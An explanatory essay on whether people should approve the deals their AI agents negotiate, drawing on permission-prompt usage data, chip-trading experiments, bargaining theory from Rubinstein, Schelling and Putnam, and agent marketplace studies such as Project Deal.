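Anthropic's earlier remedy for ignored prompts was to have users approve a whole plan instead of each action. *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that approving each action is intuitive for simple tasks, but that users sometimes tune out the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. In Plan Mode, Claude Code first shows everything it intends to do. The user can edit the plan, approves it once, and can still interrupt while the agent works. Anthropic says that users tend to most want a say in the overall strategy. Its usage figures fit that claim, since users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The comparison is loose because most single commands are harmless and plans may need correcting more often.

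Ana could also approve a plan, for example that the agent will contact forty bean sellers, favour those that deliver before seven, and pay no more than $85. She would then make one decision instead of hundreds, about things she understands. But a programming agent controls most of what happens after it presents its plan, while a bargaining agent doesn't know what the sellers will offer, and the terms that matter most to Ana emerge from the talks. She can approve the search and the price limit this way, but not the condition about beans in the lease.

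According to the technology site The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That works because a programming task lasts long enough for someone to watch it, whereas a two-second negotiation ends before anyone can interrupt.

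Another approach is to have software decide which actions a person needs to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off between fatigue and security: measures that prompt people less often usually weaken security. The one exception was screening by risk, which promised to reduce fatigue while keeping security strong, but no commercial product used it when the paper appeared in May. Anthropic's automated check, which lets safe actions pass and blocks risky ones, looks like an attempt at such screening. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, points out that users may have little or no control over these automatic reviewers. A second agent that reads Ana's deals for her might well catch more of the bad ones than she would, but somebody has to make sure it judges them by her standards.

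### The chip-trading game

In the programming studies, people let bad actions through. People may also spoil good ones, and two bargaining experiments bear on that risk. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading game.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. For each other colour, the experimenters give every player a private value drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players can see each other's chips but not each other's values. They take turns proposing to swap some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals, and each player's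 score is the increase in the value of their chips. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, moving it from the first to the second creates a gain of 70 cents, and the number of green chips given in return determines how they split it.

The experimenters recruited 216 people in the United States and put them in groups of three. Each group played two games with two, three or four colours, making 144 games in all. Every player received $4 plus their gain from one of the two games. The experimenters then gave the same starting positions to groups made up entirely of language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of statistical agents, so no person played against a machine.

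The statistical agents are called Bayesian because they start with a range of possible values for the other players and discard those that conflict with each acceptance or refusal they see. Before proposing a swap, such an agent multiplies its own gain by the probability that somebody will accept. For example, at the start of the game, an agent that values red at 90 cents would gain 10 × $0.90 − 9 × $0.50 = $4.50 by trading nine green chips for ten red. Another player should accept if they value red at less than 45 cents, and the chance that at least one of the two others does is about 63%, so the expected gain is $2.82. An even swap of ten for ten is more likely to succeed, at 69%, but would gain only $4, for an expected gain of $2.77. An even swap of three for three has the same 69% chance but an expected gain of just 83 cents. The agent therefore proposes a large swap in which it asks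 for slightly more chips than it gives.

Qian and colleagues scored each group by comparing its total gain with the largest that any redistribution of the chips could produce without leaving a player worse off than at the start. The average shares of that maximum were as follows.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
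| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between GPT-4o's results and people's are small enough to be chance, but the two played quite differently. People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. In the accepted three-colour trades, the proposer gained an average of $1.21 if human, 44 cents if GPT-4o and $3.17 if Bayesian. When everyone is equally generous, the group loses nothing in total, because each player gets back as a receiver what they gave up as a proposer. A score for the whole group therefore doesn't show how a generous agent would do against a less generous one. A café owner whose agent bargained like GPT-4o would presumably do badly against a seller's agent that bargained like the Bayesian one, though nobody tested that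 pairing.

In the game, a deal could also look good on its own but rule out a better one. One player, who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red at 10, accepted nine blue for nine red and gained $1.80. On the next turn someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2, but the player had only one red chip left. An approver who saw only the first offer would have had no reason to reject it. Qian and colleagues found many such cases among the language models, which committed their chips early. People more often rejected or failed to take gains that were still available.

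### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gave people AI help in the four-colour game. Its 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, each played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. The Advisor recommended a move and explained it, and the player could send it, change it or ignore it. The Coach waited for the player to draft a move and then commented. The Delegate chose a move and made it at once; the player could read its reasons but could not change or cancel the move. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could play any turn without help, and nobody could see whether the others were using it. A bonus tied their pay to their gains.

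Afterwards, Zhu and colleagues asked people which kind of help they would choose for another game. The Advisor was the most popular, chosen by 107 people (44%), while 52 wanted no AI, 47 (19%) chose the Delegate and 37 chose the Coach. One player who liked the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." One who preferred the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

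The results went the other way. In the earlier study, groups of people without AI reached 53.7% of the maximum gain. Groups did 0.6 percentage points better when the Advisor was available, 2.6 points better with the Coach and 8.4 points better with the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's improvement significant in their abstract, but it is significant only before a standard correction for testing three kinds of help. Without the correction, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time if the Delegate made no real difference (p = 0.033). Because each extra test makes a chance result more likely, the correction raises the figure to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the improvement is suggestive but not established.

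The comparison is also weaker because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the people without AI played in a different study at a different time. They say the pay was identical, at $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4. Zhu and colleagues also count all 216 earlier participants in the comparison group, although only a third of them played with four colours, according to the original account.

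Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a human filter. Players with the Advisor asked for help with 55% of their proposals. They then sent the recommended offer unchanged about 71% of the time, and when they changed it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The Coach had even less effect. Only about 30% of its users altered their proposal after hearing its comments, and they stuck to their first decision on other people's offers 96% of the time. The Delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged.

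The trades fit this explanation only in part. Accepted trades that began with the Advisor's help created an average of $3.20 for the two traders together (158 trades), and the Delegate's created $3.29 (160 trades). The difference was larger among trades that people proposed by hand, which created $2.68 in the Advisor games and $3.11 in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder offers raised the standard for everyone, but they concede that the people who declined to delegate may just have been better bargainers, and that people who declined the Advisor's help gained nothing from being in a game with it. In simulation, groups made up entirely of the AI agent reached 59.5%, while the Delegate groups reached about 62% even though people still made half the proposals in them by hand. If the benefit came only from removing people, the all-AI groups should have done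 best. The two figures are too close to prove much, but they hardly support removing people altogether.

Players also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took about 11 of them to respond. With the Advisor or Coach, a player had to read the advice, decide and submit in the time left, while the Delegate acted as soon as it had an answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of what looks like stubbornness may have been a shortage of time.

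### Mistakes, or wishes the game left out

Players who shrank or ignored a good proposal may have been making a mistake. Zhu and colleagues think the most likely cause is algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on a program that does better than they do, which eases when they can adjust its output. Much about the game suggests that the players were mistaken. The experimenters told them what each chip was worth to them and paid them for their gains. They were strangers who expected no further dealings, so they had little to gain from a reputation for fairness. The even swaps that people favoured are easy to see and defend, but not particularly fair. Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, and one gives the other ten green chips for ten red. The player who receives the red chips gains $4 if she values them at 90 cents each, while her partner gains only 10 cents if he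 values them at 49.

Zhu and colleagues also take the opposite view seriously. Modest, even offers may signal that a person can be trusted, so players who kept making them may have protected something the score leaves out. In Qian and colleagues' earlier survey, many participants described fairness or mutual benefit as their aim. But neither study measured whether even offers built trust, and nine turns are too few for trust to benefit the players. Some players may also have been cautious because the instructions deliberately did not mention how well the AI played. It was reasonable to hesitate before letting unfamiliar software control their bonus.

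Mistakes and lack of time seem the better explanation for the game, but people who change an agent's proposals in real deals aren't necessarily mistaken. Suppose Ana's agent proposes to buy from a new seller at $70, and she overrules it and pays her usual supplier $74. On price alone, she loses $4. But perhaps this supplier once drove through snow to bring her milk, and she expects to need him again. The experimenters could call a changed offer worse because they had assigned everything that counted in the game. Only Ana knows what counts in her deal, and she may not have told the agent all of it.

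Unlike Ana's agent, the AI in the game was also given the player's exact value for every chip. A real agent can misread what its principal wants, as many did in the Visa shopping trials, and catching such errors is one of the best reasons for a person to review a deal. The experiment excluded these errors, so it can suggest only that people add little in the easier case where the agent knows exactly what they want.

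It is also unclear whether Ana would interfere too much, as these players did, or too little, like the programmers. The setting probably matters. Bargaining was the players' whole task and every move affected their pay, so they had reason to interfere. A permission prompt interrupts someone who is doing something else. Ana is more like the programmers, because she approves deals in between serving customers.

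The models in both experiments are old. Qian and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from May 2024. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, which mostly offered one chip for one and did worse than people. Zhu and colleagues later got better-than-human results from Gemini 2.5 Flash with different instructions, so rewriting the prompt can change whether people or machines do better in this game. Newer models probably bargain better still, so each careless human change would lose more, but they still won't know about the snow unless Ana tells them.

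## Whether a slow human weakens a fast agent's position

Suppose Ana lets her agent haggle but wants to approve each counteroffer before it goes out. She takes a minute to do so, while the seller's agent replies within a second. Her involvement takes time, and she may spoil a good offer. The seller's agent may also exploit the delay by offering worse terms, since refusing them would mean a wait for her. In the standard economic model of haggling, she loses almost the whole surplus this way. But the result depends heavily on which replies she slows down, and according to an older argument, a negotiator who can't say yes without permission sometimes gets a better deal.

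### Taking turns

The model comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two sides have to divide a pie, here the $40 between Ana's reservation price of $100 and the seller's of $60. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer. They take turns with no fixed last round. They must lose something by waiting, because otherwise neither would have any reason to give way, as *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains.

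In the best-known version, delay hurts because a gain is worth less the later it arrives, which is called discounting. Ana's side is A and the seller's is B. After refusing an offer, side i needs time Δ_i to make a counteroffer, and it discounts the future at a rate r_i. A dollar that arrives after this delay is worth d_i = exp(−r_i Δ_i) dollars now, slightly less than one.

Let x be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and y the share that B keeps when B proposes. A has no reason to offer B more than B could get by refusing. If B refuses, it can keep y, but only after its own delay, so refusing is worth d_B × y. The same reasoning applies when B proposes, which gives two equations:

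1 − x = d_B × y

1 − y = d_A × x

Putting the second into the first and solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d_B) / (1 − d_A d_B)

B accepts the first offer because it gives B as much as B could expect to get by refusing. The split depends on how much each side would have lost from a delay, even though no delay occurs.

Rubinstein also proved that no other split is stable. Stable here means that neither side could gain at any point by changing its plan. Rasmusen (2001) recommends an easier proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the largest share that A could get as proposer in any stable outcome. A would accept anything above d_A M, so B can keep at least 1 − d_A M when it proposes. B will therefore refuse any offer worth less than d_B (1 − d_A M). So M can't exceed 1 − d_B (1 − d_A M), and solving for M shows that it is at most the share above. The same steps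 show that A's smallest possible share can't be lower than this, so A must get exactly that share.

When delays are short, 1 − d_i is very close to r_i Δ_i, and the share simplifies to

x ≈ r_B Δ_B / (r_A Δ_A + r_B Δ_B)

If both sides are equally patient and equally fast, each gets half, which puts the price at $80, as under Nash's rule. Making both sides ten times slower doesn't change the price. *The Rubinstein Model*, a textbook chapter (Muthoo, 1999), states the general principle that bargaining power depends on the relative size of the two sides' haggling costs, not their absolute size.

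### Sixty seconds against one

If Ana takes 60 seconds over each counteroffer and the seller's agent takes one second, with equal discount rates, her share is 1/(60 + 1) of the $40, or about 66 cents, and she pays $99.34. She gets this little even though her side proposes first, because refusing an offer delays any agreement by a minute when she does it and by only a second when the seller's agent does.

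If she approved counteroffers in ten seconds, her share would be 1/11, or $3.64. It would return to $20 if the seller's owner also took a minute over each one, or if the seller were sixty times as impatient as she is, which is conceivable for a dairy with milk about to spoil. Muthoo gives examples of parties preparing for talks by making it easier to wait, such as a union that builds up a strike fund or a firm that stockpiles finished goods. Ana could keep a spare week's beans in the cupboard, but storage costs money too, and a sixty-to-one difference in response time would be hard to offset.

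However, the 66 cents result depends on a tiny cost of delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting a minute for $40 costs less than a thousandth of a cent. In the model, Ana accepts a terrible price because she is certain that holding out would never get her a better one.

That certainty disappears if prices come in whole cents. Suppose both sides expect to settle at $80, and the seller's agent asks for $80.01. Ana would lose a cent by accepting and far less than a cent by waiting a minute to insist on $80, so she refuses. The seller's agent would refuse $79.99 for the same reason. The same reasoning holds if both sides expect $65 or $95, so the model no longer predicts a single price. They might settle on a price because it is customary or a round number, and the difference in speed might have no effect.

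Other costs of waiting are large enough to matter. At $30 an hour, each minute Ana spends on a counteroffer costs her 50 cents, while the seller's agent might spend a fraction of a cent on computing. Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each round costs each side a fixed amount. The side with the lower cost gets the whole pie if it proposes first and nearly all of it if it proposes second. Ana does as badly in this version as before, but the explanation is more believable.

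Talks can also fail while Ana is thinking. Suppose that each minute there is a one-in-ten chance that the beans go to someone else, leaving Ana with the wholesaler and the seller with its $60. A minute's wait then reduces each side's expected gain by a tenth, even if neither is impatient. The same formula applies, with d_A as the chance that the deal survives Ana's delay and d_B as the chance that it survives the seller's, and Ana gets 69 cents. Where goods sell quickly, her slowness over counteroffers could therefore be expensive, even though a minute's interest on $40 is almost nothing.

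### Slowing the refusal or slowing the deal

Ana's agent could instead haggle alone, taking a second per counteroffer like its opponent, and ask her only when it has a finished deal. She still takes a minute, but that minute now delays every possible deal equally, whatever the price and whichever side proposed it. It therefore multiplies both sides of each of the two equations by the same factor, which cancels. A refusal by either negotiator delays the deal by one second, so they split the surplus equally and Ana pays $80.

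Her attention still costs 50 cents, but only once. If the agents take this cost into account, they divide $39.50 and she ends up $19.75 better off. If she had to approve each counteroffer, she would get 66 cents in the discounting version, before subtracting the value of her time. A person who wants to approve her agent's deals therefore has a good reason to let it refuse offers and make counteroffers without her.

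In the third arrangement, Ana has to approve every reply, including acceptances, and the model's result reverses in her favour. When the seller's agent makes an offer, she takes a minute to reply whether she accepts or counters, so countering adds only the second that the agent needs to answer. When Ana makes an offer, the seller's agent can accept in a second, but if it counters, it has to wait another minute for her reply. Because refusing an offer delays the deal much less for her than for the seller, she gets 60/61 of the surplus, or $39.34, if their discount rates are equal.

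No real seller would give up $39 because a café owner is slow to say yes, which is a reason to doubt the 66 cents too. Both figures also assume strict turn-taking, with one offer per turn, but in practice a seller's agent could improve, worsen or withdraw its offer a dozen times in the minute Ana spends on it. The more modest conclusion that still holds is that a slow person weakens her agent if she makes it slower to refuse than to accept, since the other side can then profit from her reluctance to wait.

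### Rivals, secrets and deadlines

Now suppose a second seller firmly offers Ana the same order at $90, and her agent may accept without asking her. The first seller's agent then has to leave her at least $10 better off than the wholesaler would, so she pays $90 instead of $99.34, even with her slow counteroffers. If both agents are equally fast, she is already gaining $20, so a threat to leave for a gain of $10 isn't credible and the price stays at $80. (Nash's rule gave $75 in the same situation because it treated the $90 offer as what Ana gets whenever talks fail, whereas here she gets it only if she chooses to walk away.) A rival offer guarantees her a minimum gain, which she needs most when she is slow. If forty sellers undercut one another, competition largely sets the price and the pace of any single negotiation hardly matters.

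The calculation also assumed that each side knows how patient the other is. In 1985, Rubinstein let one side be unsure whether its opponent was patient or impatient. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* notes that in this version, as soon as there is any chance that the opponent is patient, the split jumps to roughly what a patient opponent would get. Only the product of impatience and delay enters the formula, so a slow side resembles an impatient one. If the seller's agent thought Ana's agent might counter in a second, it might therefore offer close to $80. The paper reasonably calls the jump "troubling", since a tiny doubt shouldn't be worth $19. The doubt also might not last, because the first sixty-second pause would tend to reveal that Ana's side is slow.

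Pauses sometimes help the person who makes them. Muthoo describes costly delay as a way to communicate private information credibly. A union that stays on strike shows that it can afford to, and a buyer who lets a day go by shows that she isn't desperate. But this works only if the other side believes the delay is a choice. If Ana's agent always takes a minute because she is making coffee, the other side learns nothing from the delay about how much she wants the beans.

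A deadline also changes the bargaining, because it creates a last offer. If talks close at eight o'clock and the seller's agent asks for $99 thirty seconds before then, Ana's agent can still accept, but Ana has no time to approve a counteroffer, so the $99 becomes an ultimatum. She could try to do the same by approving an offer early and having her agent send it in the last half-second, when the seller's agent can't counter either.

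Losing track of time can sometimes help a bargainer against a fast, well-informed opponent. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) models a bargainer who may sensibly reject an ultimatum just before the deadline because, as far as they know, there is still time to talk. The other side sees this danger and concedes near the end to save the deal. The result may not carry over to haggling about a price, because the parties in the model choose between two courses of action and can't compensate each other with money.

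### The board that cannot meet

That idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows he would. But suppose the buyer is an agent for a company whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and, under its own rules, can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

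The agent gains from being unable to concede only if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are. If the seller doesn't know about a limit, the agent loses flexibility and gains nothing. Schelling also noted that some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock, so a robber would gain nothing by threatening the driver.

Ana, by contrast, approves counteroffers from behind the counter. She is slow, so each refusal makes her wait, but she is reachable, so the seller's agent can always reply, "Ask her". She has the drawbacks of the absent board without its advantage. If she were asleep, her position would be much closer to the board's. Suppose the seller has to sell the goods by midnight, Ana won't wake until six, and her agent can prove that it has no authority to pay more than $70. The seller can then take $70 or do without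 her order.

The proof could come from a signed digital mandate like those some payment systems use, but Ana would have to choose the visible number carefully. Showing her true limit of $100 would reveal too much, and a lower cap could lose her deals she would have liked. Suppose she doesn't know whether the seller's minimum is $60 or $75. Without a cap, Nash's rule gives a price of $80 or $87.50, so she gains $20 or $12.50. With a visible and immovable cap of $70, she gains $30 if the minimum is $60 and nothing if it is $75. The cap raises her expected gain only if she thinks there is more than about a 56% chance that the minimum is $60.

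The other side can look for a way round the limit. In another of Schelling's examples, the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, the other side could send a message to Ana's phone saying that her agent is about to lose her a good order. If she sees it in time, she has good reason to raise the cap, so the commitment is reliable only while she can't be reached.

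Sellers can commit themselves too. If both sides know each other's limits and can make a binding final offer whenever they like, Schelling wrote, the first to do so wins. Ana can still be first against a faster agent, because she can set her cap the evening before the agents start exchanging messages. But both sides may commit without knowing what the other has done, as when two binding letters cross in the post. If her agent is tied to $70 and the seller's to $90, they miss a deal that would have been worth a combined $40 to the two sides.

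Reputation can serve the same purpose. A negotiator in many similar talks can argue that a concession in one would spread to the rest. A big seller's agent can make this argument to Ana, but she can't make it in return because she buys for only one café. A company that supplies agents to thousands of cafés perhaps could, if sellers had learned that its agents never exceed their caps.

### Approval at home

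Ana's approval of a finished deal resembles a legislature's vote on a treaty. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and each side's constituents then vote to ratify or reject it. Any amendment reopens the talks. Putnam called the agreements that a side's constituents would ratify its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, so larger ones make agreement more likely. But a negotiator whose constituents would accept almost anything is easy to push into concessions, while one with a small win-set can answer a demand with "I could never get it accepted at home".

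American diplomats used this in the negotiations over the Panama Canal. The Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators, the two-thirds needed to ratify it. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate.

The warning relied on the Senate being harder to please than the president. Ana may be no harder to please than her own agent. If the seller's agent believes she would approve any price up to $100, her win-set covers the entire range and her approval adds nothing to her bargaining power. But if she is known to reject anything above $75 because she feels cheated by it, even when the wholesaler would cost her more, prices above $75 are unavailable. Nash's rule then picks $75, the closest remaining price to $80. A larger company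 could get the same effect from a purchasing committee with a firm budget, which sellers might find more believable.

A small win-set can also prevent a deal, as Putnam illustrates with the Falkland Islands. Before the 1982 war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one country or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. Putnam distinguishes deliberately breaking a promise from "involuntary defection", in which a negotiator agrees in good faith and then can't get the deal ratified. The other side often can't tell which has happened, and some negotiators pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the other governments worried that Carter might not be able to deliver what he promised on oil prices. The Americans had to persuade them that Congress limited what he could offer, but also that he could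 carry out what he did offer.

An agent whose principal often turns down its finished deals will have the same trouble. Sellers may stop giving it their best price or ask for a deposit before negotiating. They may also insist that it get enough authority in advance, as Putnam says opponents do to prevent this tactic.

### Going to someone else

Whether "Ana has to agree" wins a concession depends largely on what the seller would lose by walking away. The United States could negotiate over the Panama Canal only with Panama, but Ana's seller can probably find another café. If one will pay $72, the seller's reservation price is $72, and Ana's cap of $70 ends the negotiation, however credible it is. The tactic suits deals in which the two parties are worth much more to each other than to anyone else, such as renewing the lease on her premises or selling her a coffee blend that the roaster made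 only for her. Ana is one of many buyers of ordinary milk, so a long wait or an awkward condition gives the seller's agent a reason to try another buyer.

An experiment by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University suggests that this could badly hurt a slow seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might need to find a restaurant with a particular Mexican dish, outdoor seating and live music. It searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received priced proposals and paid for one. In other runs, the businesses were contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

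The order in which proposals arrived strongly affected which one customers' agents took, while a business's position in the search results made little difference to the stronger models. The agents took the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but the ratio was only 4.5 in their most balanced result, where GPT-4.1, hiring contractors, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

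Suppose Ana also sells office lunches and approves each quote before her agent sends it. If three rivals' agents quote within a second, customers' agents like these would rarely wait for her quote, even if it were cheaper. She would usually get no deal, whereas a slow party in the alternating-offers model still gets a share of the surplus, though a poor one. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. They also suggest keeping people in control of high-stakes transactions, which would be hard for a business to do if all its rivals had stopped doing so.

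The figures alone don't show that the customers lost anything. In the test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical except for their place in the list. If they were also otherwise identical when the researchers varied the order of proposals, taking the first was harmless, since waiting would have brought nothing better. A more worrying result came from another experiment, in which customers' total gains fell as the researchers increased the number of search results from three to a hundred. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. More choice should not make a careful shopper worse off. The researchers suspect that agents with longer lists contacted unsuitable businesses and accepted their poor early proposals, but they did not test that explanation separately.

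These are 2024 and 2025 models in a market with invented customers, where no agent could learn from its earlier purchases. It should also be possible to change the buyer's agent's tendency to take the first offer, unlike Ana's reading speed. A buyer could tell her agent to wait two minutes and compare the offers that have arrived, or a marketplace could collect offers for a fixed time and consider them together, as batch auctions do. Either rule would give a seller who needs sixty seconds the same chance as a seller who needs one second.

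## How well agents represent the people they bargain for

So far, Ana's agent has mostly known what she wants and haggled about as well as the seller's agent. A real agent may misunderstand what its principal wants and skilfully negotiate the wrong deal, or it may understand perfectly but accept poor terms.

As before, Ana needs her milk by seven, though delivery at noon would be $6 cheaper. If the milk came at noon, she would have to send someone to buy milk at the corner shop before she opens, which costs her $15. An agent that haggles badly pays $6 more than a good one for the same order. The amounts below are her gains compared with paying the wholesaler $100.

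| | Agent knows about the milk | Agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Haggles well | Pays $80, delivery before seven, gains $20 | Pays $74, delivery at noon, gains $11 |
| Haggles badly | Pays $86, delivery before seven, gains $14 | Pays $80, delivery at noon, gains $5 |

Misunderstanding costs her $9 and weak haggling costs her $6, but she couldn't work this out from the prices on her receipts. The cheapest order is only the third best for her, and the best and worst orders both cost $80.

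Ana would find out about the milk on the first morning. But she doesn't see the offers her agent refuses, so she might never find out that it turned down a roaster whose beans she would have loved and bought beans she merely likes. Weak haggling is also hard to notice, because sellers don't reveal the lowest price they would take. If Ana paid $86, she wouldn't know that the seller would have taken $80. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents.

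### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is one of the few experiments in which agents acted for real people on both sides and traded real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal once trading began, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

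Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. The employees didn't know which one it was, or how the markets differed, until they answered a survey about all four.

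### What an agent learns in a few minutes

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but missed that he already had the board, which made the purchase pointless. This may not have come up in the interview because people shopping for themselves don't need to be told what they own.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up published in September, measured this kind of misunderstanding. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*) each brought in a book to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read, then sent an agent to swap the book for a better one. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's.

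Agents and the people they represented ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent put about 27 in the right order, while a random ranking would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and across 201 people it is clearly better than chance. But the agents still got about two pairs in five wrong. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

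Ana's order is probably easier to represent than taste in books, which is hard to describe or price. She can state the quantity of milk and the delivery time, so she may lose more from weak haggling than from her agent misunderstanding her. Even so, her agent won't know what she values as exactly as the AI in the chip-trading game did.

### What a stronger model is worth

In Project Deal, the same item often sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could measure the haggling separately. It estimates that an item brought in $2.68 more when Opus sold it than when Haiku did, and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it. Each difference was around an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

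These estimates are somewhat uncertain because Opus may have found better trading opportunities, which Anthropic acknowledges would exaggerate the model's effect on prices. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for the stronger one.

Researchers outside Anthropic found a similar pattern with other companies' models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, and each model played both buyer and seller. (This is a different Zhu from the one who studied chip trading.) The products and list prices were real, but the negotiations were simulated. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

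The researchers' baseline was a set of negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. When they gave the buyer one of three weaker models, the buyer paid up to about 2% more. When they gave the seller a weaker model, the seller received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5, the weakest. They also tried six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and found that larger ones got better deals in both roles. They worry about shoppers who rely on a small model on a phone while the merchant uses a large one in a data centre.

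The choice of seller's model affected the discount more than the choice of buyer's model. Discounts differed by up to 2.6 percentage points among buyer models facing a GPT-3.5 seller, and by up to 14.9 points among seller models facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. One possible reason is that only the seller's agent was told how low the price could go, so its skill could affect the price more. If the seller's model also matters more in real shops, a better agent would help Ana less than it would help her supplier.

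The advantage also depends on what the other side uses. In Project Deal, a seller who switched from Haiku to Opus raised the price by an estimated $2.68, and a buyer who did the same lowered it by $2.45. Each has a reason to pay for the stronger agent whatever the other does, but if both switched, the price would rise by only 23 cents and both would be paying more for their agents. Together they would gain only if stronger agents find worthwhile deals that weaker ones miss. The two extra deals per person might be evidence of this, though in a mixed market some may have come at the expense of people with Haiku.

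A better negotiator is also less useful when it has misunderstood the person it represents. Anthropic re-ran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, using Opus instead of Haiku improved an agent's result by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was based on the ranking Claude had made for each person. The score therefore measured how well the agent did by its own estimate of the person's preferences. If the agents' rankings were as unreliable for the traded books as for the ten in the test, some of these improvements would have given people a book they liked less.

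### Whether the losers noticed

In the Project Deal survey, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic draws the "uncomfortable implication" that in real markets, people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

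The employees also ranked the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku market. If people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would turn up about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

That result is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, the usual test would count the result as significant only if at least 20 were on the same side. If 61% of people really do prefer what Opus gets them, as in this sample, a study this size would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting that preference. The fairness ratings are more persuasive, because people were judging individual deals and the averages are almost identical.

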